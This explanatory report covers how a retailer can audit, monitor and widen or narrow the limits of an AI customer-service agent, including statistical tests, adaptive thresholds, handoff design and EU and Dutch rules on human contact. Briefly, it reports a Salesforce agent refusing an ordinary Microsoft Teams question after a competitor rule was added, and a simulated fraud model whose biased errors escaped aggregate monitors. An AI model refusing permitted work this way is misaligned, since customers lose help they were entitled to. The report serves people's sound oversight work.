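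Related research uses the term selective labels. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the candidates it hires. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is among the cases a person selected, not among all cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person may have used information that the records lack. Adjusting for recorded differences between the selected and unselected cases may therefore not be enough. For example, if staff take over refunds whenever a message strikes them as odd, the refunds they leave to the agent may look the same on file as the ones they take over but have a different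 error rate.

The retailer has plenty of evidence about whether to raise the agent's 50-dollar refund ceiling, because every refund above it goes to a person, but little evidence about whether to lower it, because nobody checks the smaller refunds.

### Random audits

The remedy is to have a person check a random sample of the cases the agent completed. If the agent completes 2,000 cases a week, auditing 5% of them yields 100 labels and costs about $400, at the ordinary price of about $4 per review.

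With the same audit rate for every intent, only 18 of those labels would be for refunds, where errors cost the most. The retailer can audit refunds more often and order status less often, as in this four-week example:

| Intent | Cases completed | Audit rate | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 5,600 | 2% | 112 | 3 | 150 | $1,200 |
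| Address change | 960 | 7.5% | 72 | 3 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Refund | 1,440 | 15% | 216 | 12 | 80 | $4,800 |
| Total | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 18 | 270 | $7,600 |

The auditors found 18 errors in 400 cases, or 4.5%, but this overstates the agent's error rate because refunds make up over half the audits but less than a fifth of all cases. To correct this, the retailer divides each error by the chance that its case would be audited. An order status error counts as 1/0.02, or 50 errors, and a refund error as 1/0.15, or about 6.7. The corrected total is 270 errors in 8,000 cases, or 3.4%.

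With the uneven audit rates, the standard error of the cost estimate is about $1,700. If the retailer audited every intent at 5%, it would need the same number of labels, but the standard error would be about $2,600. The refund estimate is still rough, because twelve errors in 216 audits are compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 9.5%, which includes the break-even rate of 6.7%.

Having a language model judge every case can make estimates from the same number of human labels more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) starts with a prediction of the human label for each case, which can use the model's verdict. For each audited case, it adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the chance of an audit. The average over all cases is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided the evaluator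 sets the audit chances in advance and selects the audits at random. Better predictions make the average more precise. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct every agent's results left one agent's success rate wrong by 24.5 percentage points on average. Random audits kept that bias below 0.3 points.

### Looking at the results every week

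The tests in the previous section assume that the retailer decides how many cases to label before it looks at the results. After launch, new labels arrive every week. If the retailer reruns the test each week and widens the limit the first time the agent passes, every extra test increases the chance that the agent passes by luck.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 cases and recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the streams. An interval designed to hold at all times contained it every time in 99.5% of the streams, but was wider.

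One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose the retailer wants to raise its refund ceiling from 50 to 100 dollars. The earlier break-even formula implies that letting the agent issue a 100-dollar refund is worthwhile only if its error rate is below 4/110, or about 3.6%. Staff currently decide about 60 refunds between 50 and 100 dollars each week, and each decision provides a label.

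The retailer opens an imaginary account with 1 dollar and bets that the error rate is below 3.6%. Each refund the agent gets right multiplies the balance by 1.018, and each one it gets wrong multiplies it by 0.518. If the error rate is exactly 3.6%, the average multiplier is:

0.964 × 1.018 + 0.036 × 0.518 = 1

At higher error rates it is below 1. If the agent is no better than the limit, the account can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer checks it. Once the account reaches 20 dollars, the retailer can raise the ceiling.

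The retailer can stop as soon as the account reaches 20 dollars, or continue after a bad start, without invalidating the test. This flexibility requires more evidence. The account takes 168 correct refunds in a row to reach 20 dollars, whereas a test with a fixed sample requires 82. Each error means about 37 more correct refunds are needed. An agent that gets 1% of these refunds wrong would need about 270 refunds on average, or four and a half weeks' worth.

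Ameur and colleagues combine many bets of different sizes. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) compares service designs using intervals with the same property, and these intervals remain valid even if earlier results determine which cases people audit next. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee requires independent cases and an agent that doesn't change. If the retailer installs a new model, the account goes back to 1 dollar.

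### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A program can also move the threshold after every case. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes a prediction method that becomes more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each success. The caution setting can't leave a limited range, so its increases and decreases must nearly cancel out over time. The long-run error rate therefore approaches the target, even if the data keep changing.

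That method has to see every outcome, which the retailer can't. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, solve this by combining a threshold with random spot checks. A person reviews every case below the threshold and a small share γ of the cases above it. In the version closest to the retailer's needs, the target α limits unreviewed errors as a share of all cases. If a spot check finds an error, the program raises the threshold by:

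η × ((1 − γ) / γ − α)

After any other case, it lowers the threshold by η × α, where η is a step size the company chooses. With η at 0.01, 5% spot checks and a 2% target, the threshold falls by 0.0002 per case and rises by 0.19 for each error a spot check finds. The rise is large because, with only 5% of cases checked, each error found represents about 20 errors.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that after T cases, the expected share of unreviewed errors is at most α + (1/η + 1/γ) / T. The proof assumes that the reviewer is always right and corrects each error found, but it assumes nothing about the data or the quality of the scores. At the retailer's settings, the second term is at most 120/T, so it takes 12,000 cases to bring the limit down to 3%, or 40 weeks for address changes alone at 300 a week.

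The settings also make the threshold change sharply. One error found at a threshold of 0.90 would raise it to 1.09, and the agent would escalate all of the next 450 cases. A step size of 0.001 would make the jumps a tenth as large, but the 3% limit would then require 102,000 cases.

A long-run average target still allows high error rates in some periods and for some intents. A low error rate in spring can offset a very high one in December, although *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods. As with the pooled guarantees in the previous section, the agent can also meet the overall target with a high error rate for refunds. Running the method separately for each intent solves this second problem, but each intent then has the slow guarantee just described.

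The retailer could let such a program raise a threshold automatically but require a person to decide whether to lower one. The agent would escalate more often than necessary, but a quiet period couldn't lead the program to widen the agent's authority without anyone noticing.

### When the total stays the same

A serious change can go unnoticed when the overall rate stays stable. Aldridge and Krawciw show this with a simulated fraud model that approves or declines payments in batches of 1,000. About 4% of payments are fraudulent, and the model declines any payment whose estimated chance of fraud exceeds about 9%. Three in ten customers belong to a segment with no extra risk.

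After batch 300, a retrained model starts treating membership in that segment as a sign of fraud. The simulated company also adjusts the model to keep its overall decline rate unchanged, which Aldridge and Krawciw describe as standard practice.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall decline rate | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Honest customers declined, affected segment | 11.2% | 25.4% |
| Honest customers declined, everyone else | 11.2% | 5.3% |

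In the 200 batches that followed, neither the decline rate nor the losses from fraud triggered an alarm, but Aldridge and Krawciw's own monitor did after 13 batches. It tracks the cost of wrong decisions relative to how badly the model misjudged those payments. This ratio falls when the model's mistakes shift from close calls to confident errors. The monitor's main advantage is that it works without information about the segments. It is less reliable when the change is smaller, and it detected 83% of cases in a weaker version of the same drift.

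A company that already tracked the affected segment could have noticed sooner, because each batch contains about 290 honest customers from it and the jump from 11.2% to 25.4% is more than seven times the usual sampling error. But the simulation shows which customers were honest. A real company wouldn't know this about the customers it declined, because a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback. This is the apple-tasting problem with the roles reversed, and the company would have to investigate a random sample of declined payments.

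The retailer could create the same blind spot by adjusting its refund threshold every month to keep the reviewers' workload steady. If a new model gave lower scores to customers who write in a second language, more of those customers and fewer of the others would wait for a person, but the total would stay the same.

The retailer should split its figures by intent and by a few customer groups chosen in advance, such as language, sales channel, and new or returning customers. Escalation and refusal rates need no labels, so the retailer can compare them across groups every week. Comparing accuracy takes longer, because 54 refund audits a week spread over four groups give only 13 or 14 each. It would be unwise to set a separate threshold for each group from so few labels. In tests on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that one method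 of calibrating each group separately fell short of its target coverage in 71% of high-risk subgroups.

### A rule for changing the limits

The retailer should write down what will change a limit before it sees the results. For example:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The account for one intent or ceiling reaches 20 dollars | Widen that limit only, at first for a random 10% of the newly allowed cases |
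| Audits show an error rate above break-even | Send that intent to people until someone finds the cause |
| One serious error | Narrow the limit the same day |
| New model version or rewritten instructions | Return actions that change records to draft mode and test again |
| New returns policy or product line | Test the affected intents again |

Changing one limit at a time makes it easier to tell what each change did. If the retailer raised the refund ceiling and relaxed address changes in the same week, either could have caused a rise in complaints. Raising one limit can also make the agent reach another more often. Another 60 refunds a week averaging 75 dollars would add about 640 dollars a day to the 1,250 that the agent already pays out, bringing it close to the 2,000-dollar daily total. On busy days many of the newly allowed refunds would still go to staff, so the retailer would have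 to decide later whether to raise that total too.

Whether an error is "serious" has to depend on its kind, because ordinary errors are expected. At the rate in the audit example, the agent makes about 20 wrong refunds a week, and the retailer would never automate anything if each one triggered a suspension. A payment to the wrong person, a duplicate payment or a refund above the enforced ceiling is serious because it suggests that a control has failed and could fail again immediately. Suspending automatic refunds for two days sends about 100 cases to staff and costs about $400, less than a faulty agent could pay out in one day.

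To detect a gradual rise in errors, the retailer can use a second account to bet that the refund error rate is above 6.7%. Each audited error multiplies the balance by 1.93, and each correct refund multiplies it by 0.93. If the error rate jumped to 20%, a new account would reach 20 dollars after about 40 audits on average, less than a week's worth. An old account could take much longer because months of good results would have nearly emptied it. Opening a new account each month keeps the test responsive and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per account.

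A vendor may change the model with little notice. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend logging the vendor's model name and version with every decision, so that a company can trace a sudden change in results to an update. The company can then replay labelled cases through the new version and run it in shadow mode before restoring the old limits.

### The cost of waiting

Too much caution also costs money. If the agent gets 1% of the 60 weekly refunds between 50 and 100 dollars wrong, the errors would cost about 51 dollars a week, while reviewing the refunds costs 240 dollars. Each week of waiting therefore costs the retailer 189 dollars, and the four and a half weeks of testing cost about 850 dollars, not counting the customers' time.

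If the error rate were 6.3%, as in the earlier example of inflated scores, widening would cost about 81 dollars a week more than reviewing. So an unnecessary week of review costs more than a week with the ceiling too high. Considering only money, the retailer could reasonably raise the ceiling when the account reaches 5 dollars instead of 20. The chance of a false pass could then be as high as 20%, but the average test would shorten to about 145 refunds. The stricter test makes more sense for address changes, where much of the harm falls on the customer.

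Salesforce, a business software company, quickly widened the role of the AI agent that answers questions on its help site. The agent runs on Agentforce, which Salesforce sells. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a planned four-week rollout that began in autumn 2024 with 10% of logged-in users. According to VentureBeat, the agent had about 126 conversations in its first week, and the team read them all.

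Reading them revealed faults that a score might not have shown. When customers mentioned the product "live chat", the agent treated it as a request for a person. It also recommended a competitor's product. After the team told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a question about connecting Microsoft Teams. A later answer cited release notes from 2018. A few weeks after launch, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team it was being too conservative, and the rollout sped up. By the following July the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week.

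The early sample was too small to establish a low error rate. Even 126 conversations without a mistake would have ruled out only rates above about 2.3%. But the agent mainly explained how to do things rather than doing them for customers, so most mistakes probably did little harm. That makes Benioff's decision easier to defend than the same decision about refunds would be.

LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, still requires a person to approve changes to production data. Its engineers accept the delay but acknowledge that it is a burden for frequent, low-risk changes. Confidence affects how their incident-response agent presents its findings, not whether it acts. With moderate confidence, it posts a draft fix labelled as speculative. The same agent once investigated a single incident several times and proposed duplicate code changes because it had no record of its earlier runs.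 Because a person decides on every proposal, LegalZoom largely avoids the missing-feedback problem. However, it publishes no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether any of its changes are ready for automation.

### Why resolution rates mislead

Salesforce publishes more figures than LegalZoom, but they are self-reported, and the main one is the share of conversations "resolved". In a post on its support metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff to a human. It counts a conversation as abandoned only if the customer leaves before asking a question. If a customer asks a question, gets a useless answer and gives up, the conversation therefore counts as resolved. Salesforce also tracks a stricter measure, the cases in which customers confirm that the agent solved their problem.

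Suppose the retailer's agent has 1,000 conversations. It helps 600 customers, 150 give up and 250 reach a person, so the resolution rate is 75%. If the retailer then makes the link to a human harder to find and 100 of those 250 give up instead, the resolution rate rises to 85%, even though the agent still helps only 600 customers and 100 are worse off.

Salesforce originally aimed to hand only 1% of conversations to people. According to ITWeb, Jim Roth, president of Salesforce Customer Success, said customer feedback showed that this target had made it too difficult to reach a human.

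The published rates have also fallen as use has grown. Salesforce reported about 85% in mid-2025 and 70% of 4.3 million inquiries by June 2026. For Japanese, the reported figure was 86% after 12,000 conversations and 77% after more than 50,000. If both figures are cumulative, the rate among the later conversations was about 74%. Early results were a poor guide to later ones, possibly because the agent received harder questions or the company changed how it counts.

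TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users* reports that Salesforce planned to charge for each resolution, except when the customer abandons the conversation, is transferred to a person or gives negative feedback. If "abandoned" has the same narrow meaning in Salesforce's pricing, a company would still pay when customers gave up without saying so.

The retailer shouldn't use a resolution rate to justify widening a limit. It can provisionally count a case as resolved if the customer doesn't contact the retailer again about the same order within 14 days, then use the random audits to find out how many of those cases the agent got right. The audits would include customers who gave up, whom a count of repeat contacts would miss.

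## Handing a case to a person

Both limits protect the customer only if the escalated case reaches a person who can see what has happened and has the knowledge and authority to decide. The Instagram users who lost their accounts and could not reach anyone did not have this protection.

### What a review costs

The retailer's 4-dollar review pays for eight minutes of staff time at 30 dollars an hour. It leaves out what escalation costs the customer, part of which comes back to the retailer as lost business. A fuller estimate for refunds might look like this:

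| Part of the cost | Assumption | Average per case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Eight minutes at $30 an hour | $4.00 |
| Waiting | Lost goodwill | $0.50 |
| Repetition | Lost goodwill when customers explain the problem again | $0.50 |
| Abandonment | 2% give up a refund they were owed, at $100 each | $2.00 |
| Total | | $7.00 |

The 100 dollars is the retailer's earlier estimate for a wrongful refusal, reused here because a customer who gives up in the queue is no better off than one the agent turned down. At 7 dollars per review, the refund threshold falls from 0.933 to 0.883. Repetition also uses staff time, and if the customer spends two of the eight minutes retelling the story, a good handover note could save a dollar per case.

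If a company with 10,000 chats a week raises its escalation rate from 20% to 30%, its staff get another 1,000 cases a week, which take about 133 hours at eight minutes each. That is enough work for four or five people who each spend 30 hours a week on cases. The extra reviews cost $4,000 a week in staff time, or $7,000 including the cost to customers. If every extra case were a refund where an error costs $60, the reviews would have to prevent at least 117 errors a week to cover the $7,000.

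If the company doesn't hire anyone, customers wait much longer. Suppose its team has 320 hours a week for escalated cases. At a 20% escalation rate, the cases take 267 hours, but at 30% they take 400, so the backlog grows by 600 cases a week.

Waits become long even before the team runs out of time. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and customers arriving at random, the average wait is:

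handling time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases. With eight-minute cases, the average wait is 32 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 72 minutes at 90%. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same workload, but their waits also rise steeply as they approach capacity. An extra escalation therefore adds more waiting time in a busy week than in a quiet one.

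### Transfer, approval and review afterwards

A person can take over the whole conversation, approve one action before it takes effect, or check the case after it ends. They need different information for each task.

| Form | What the person decides | What the person must see |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Everything from here on | The full conversation, the identity checks completed, every action taken and every promise made |
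| Approval | Whether one action goes ahead | The exact action, amount and recipient, with the records and policy passage that support it |
| Review afterwards | Whether the agent was right | The records and policy as they stood at the time, and what happened next |

When an agent transfers a case, it usually writes a summary so that the customer doesn't have to start again, but the summary can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent opened the wrong order, it will summarize that order, and the person taking over may spend several minutes on it before noticing. The handover screen should therefore take the order number and payment history directly from the retailer's systems and show the customer's own words beside the summary. It should also give the reason for the transfer, since an unclear request and a suspected impostor need different next steps.

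Approval takes less time if the request is specific. For the 80-dollar kettle, the reviewer needs the price paid, the delivery date, the photo of the damage, the relevant rule and any earlier refunds to the same customer. A button labeled "Approve refund?" provides none of this. The reviewer must also be able to change the amount or ask for another photo, because someone who can only accept or reject may accept a proposal that is slightly wrong.

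Reviewing a case after the agent has acted can't prevent the first loss, so it suits errors the retailer can tolerate or correct. A check the next day is usually too late for an address change on a shipped parcel. The random audits also review cases afterwards.

### Whether reviewers really check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A reviewer may approve a wrong refund because the agent proposed it, or overlook a problem because the agent didn't mention it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling many requests, most of which are fine. If a reviewer sees 60 proposals a day and 95% are right, only three are wrong, and approving the other 57 quickly saves time without causing an error.

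Careless review can cost more than no review. Suppose 15% of the refunds sent to staff for approval are wrong, and catching every error would save an average of $9 per refund reviewed. If reviewers catch only 60% of the errors, the average saving falls to $5.40, and 6% of the refunds they review still end in an error, twice the reviewer error rate assumed earlier. Review covers the cost of staff time only if reviewers catch at least 44% of the errors, and its full $7 cost only if they catch at least 78%.

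The retailer can measure its own catch rate by planting test cases, which are proposals that contain a known mistake and that the payment service will never carry out. If it plants 40 in a month and reviewers catch 26, the catch rate is 65%, although with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Review therefore saves enough to cover its staff time, but probably not its full cost. The test costs $160 in staff time. Reviewers should know that such cases exist, and the mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a refund for the wrong item, because an absurd amount would be too easy to spot.

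Another remedy is to have reviewers look at the photo and the policy and enter an amount before they see the agent's proposal. This makes it harder to accept the agent's answer by default, but it takes longer. If it adds two minutes, which costs one dollar, and raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%, it saves $1.80 per case before that dollar is subtracted when 15% of proposals are wrong, but only 60 cents when 5% are. With those figures, the method is worth using only where more than about 8% of proposals are wrong. The retailer can test whether the catch rate rises by using the method on a random half of the planted cases.

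Sending reviewers fewer requests directly helps with fatigue. A program can check the price, the delivery date and earlier refunds, so the reviewer only has to judge the photo. Once the agent has passed the test for a higher refund ceiling, raising the ceiling removes some requests altogether. The remaining requests will be harder on average, so the team shouldn't expect to process them at the old speed. A target of 20 approvals an hour allows three minutes each instead of eight, and would undo most of these remedies.

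### Triggers that override the score

Some conversations should go to a person no matter how high the agent's confidence in its answer is. For example, a person may need to handle a call about cancelling a dead relative's subscription, even if the agent can cancel it correctly.

In November 2026, the Dutch consumer regulator ACM and data protection regulator AP published draft guidance on this subject. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot* reports that the regulators want organizations to decide in advance which questions a chatbot should not handle, such as those involving illness, debt, death or divorce. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM*, they included debt because people who can't get a clear answer about a bill may see their problems pile up.

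Signs of vulnerability are hard to detect reliably, so the trigger will produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 weekly chats involve a vulnerable customer, and a program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Staff would receive 90 customers who need them and 495 who don't. At $7 each, the 585 transfers would cost about $4,100, which is worthwhile if each correct transfer prevents more than about $46 of harm. The agent shouldn't question customers about an illness to make the flag more accurate, because under the draft guidance organizations also shouldn't collect more personal data than they need.

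A request for a human is much easier to recognize. Welingelichte Kringen describes a familiar failure in which a customer asks for an employee and the chatbot asks what the question is about. The draft guidance's preferred option is to let customers choose between the chatbot and a person at the start, and the alternative is a separate button in the chat. An ordinary program can handle the button, so the transfer doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The agent could still offer to answer a simple question while the customer waits. However, a transfer must not bypass the safe zone. An impostor can also ask for a human, so staff still have to verify the customer's identity before they change an account email.

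The agent should also transfer the case when a customer threatens legal action or mentions a regulator or a lawyer, because anything it writes about fault or compensation may later count against the company. It can acknowledge the message and say when someone will respond, but it should not argue the case. The system should preserve the conversation.

A program, rather than the agent, should count failed attempts, because an agent that misunderstands the customer may also misjudge whether it is making progress. The draft guidance recommends limiting the number of clarifying questions and transferring customers before they leave in frustration. The program should include recent conversations in its count. Otherwise, a customer who closes the chat and starts again will have to go through two more failed attempts before being transferred.

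None of these triggers requires staff to be available all night, since the draft guidance accepts a reply within a reasonable time. Outside working hours, the retailer's agent should create the case, tell the customer when to expect an answer, and stop trying to resolve the matter itself.

### When a handoff helps

Dutch customers' experiences suggest that customers most need a person after a chatbot has failed. *Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder*, from the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond, covers a survey of more than 10,000 panel members and an inspection of 100 companies. Of the members surveyed, 71.2% said they got no answer or help from the chatbot, 17.7% got partial help and 10.3% got an answer or help. The association adds in *Echte medewerker moeilijker te bereiken door chatbot* (2026) that those who got no answer then found it difficult or impossible to reach an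 employee.

Conversations tended to get stuck on unusual questions. Fewer than half of the chatbots always made clear when they didn't understand or had no answer, and some kept repeating the same reply. The energy company Essent handled this better, with a chatbot that says when it has no answer and asks whether to find an employee. Panel members who liked chatbots mostly valued their speed on simple questions, where a transfer would only have added a wait.

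The survey relies on customers' memories, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to describe them. It also covers many kinds of chatbots, perhaps including older scripted ones, since only 14 of the 100 companies clearly stated that they used AI. But it includes customers who gave up without getting help, whom Salesforce's resolution rate can count as successes.

A survey can't show whether an earlier transfer would have made these customers happier. Customers who reach a person after three useless answers are already annoyed, so a simple comparison could make transfers look harmful when the AI agent caused the annoyance. The retailer could test this by randomly assigning borderline cases to either an immediate transfer or one more attempt by the AI agent. It would need about 300 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 80%.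 The results must include customers who leave before reaching anyone, because otherwise long queues would seem to improve satisfaction by removing the least patient people. Cases that set off an overriding trigger should stay out of the experiment and go straight to staff.

### Where the law requires a person

European Union law gives customers no general right to speak to a person, but several narrower duties are already in force. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

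Refusing a refund on a 12-dollar item probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing an account that a customer depends on for income might be. European regulators' guidance on the article says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who approves everything would not meet that standard.

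Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required that it be clear to customers when they are communicating with an AI chatbot, according to ID.nl's *Chatbots bij de klantenservice*. This doesn't entitle them to contact with a person, but the Digital Services Act requires online platforms such as social media and marketplaces to offer at least two means of contact, at most one of them fully automated. A retailer that sells only its own goods would probably fall outside that rule, but could come under it if it opened a marketplace for other sellers.

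Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* notes that the European Commission's review identified the lack of a right to human contact across sectors as a gap. The planned Digital Fairness Act could close it. The Commission had scheduled its proposal for the third quarter of 2026, but the proposal would create no duty until the EU adopted it. Dutch News' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025) reports that ACM and AP urged the Commission to include rules that make chatbots fair, recognizable and accessible.

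Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) allows companies to use AI but refers to an obligation to provide a human agent when the customer asks for one. According to the preamble, this person must have suitable training. Companies must also answer in the language the customer used, so a transfer to someone who can't speak it would not be enough.

The Spanish law covers basic services such as energy, passenger transport and post, whatever the size of the company. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers in Spain, wherever they are based, if in the previous financial year they had at least 250 workers, more than 50 million euros in turnover or a balance sheet of more than 43 million euros. The law still applies if another company runs the customer service, so buying an agent from a vendor doesn't remove the duty. Finance and telecommunications companies follow their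 own sector's rules first.

According to CAEB's *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026), a circular from a business association, the law took effect on December 28, 2025. The preamble gives companies six months to adapt, which would have ended in June 2026, but Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* gives a deadline of December 28, 2026. Given this disagreement, it is safer to treat the duty as already binding.

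In the Netherlands, the draft from ACM and AP is non-binding guidance, and ignoring it carries no fine. Organizations and consumers can comment until January 11, 2027, before the final version appears. The draft builds on binding rules, such as those that require companies to give consumers a phone number and email address before they enter into a contract online, and online services to make quick, direct contact possible. Not all companies comply. Consumentenbond could not find a phone number for 23 of the 100 companies it inspected, although companies have had to publish one since May 2022.

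U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. If enacted, the bill would require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a human agent in the United States.
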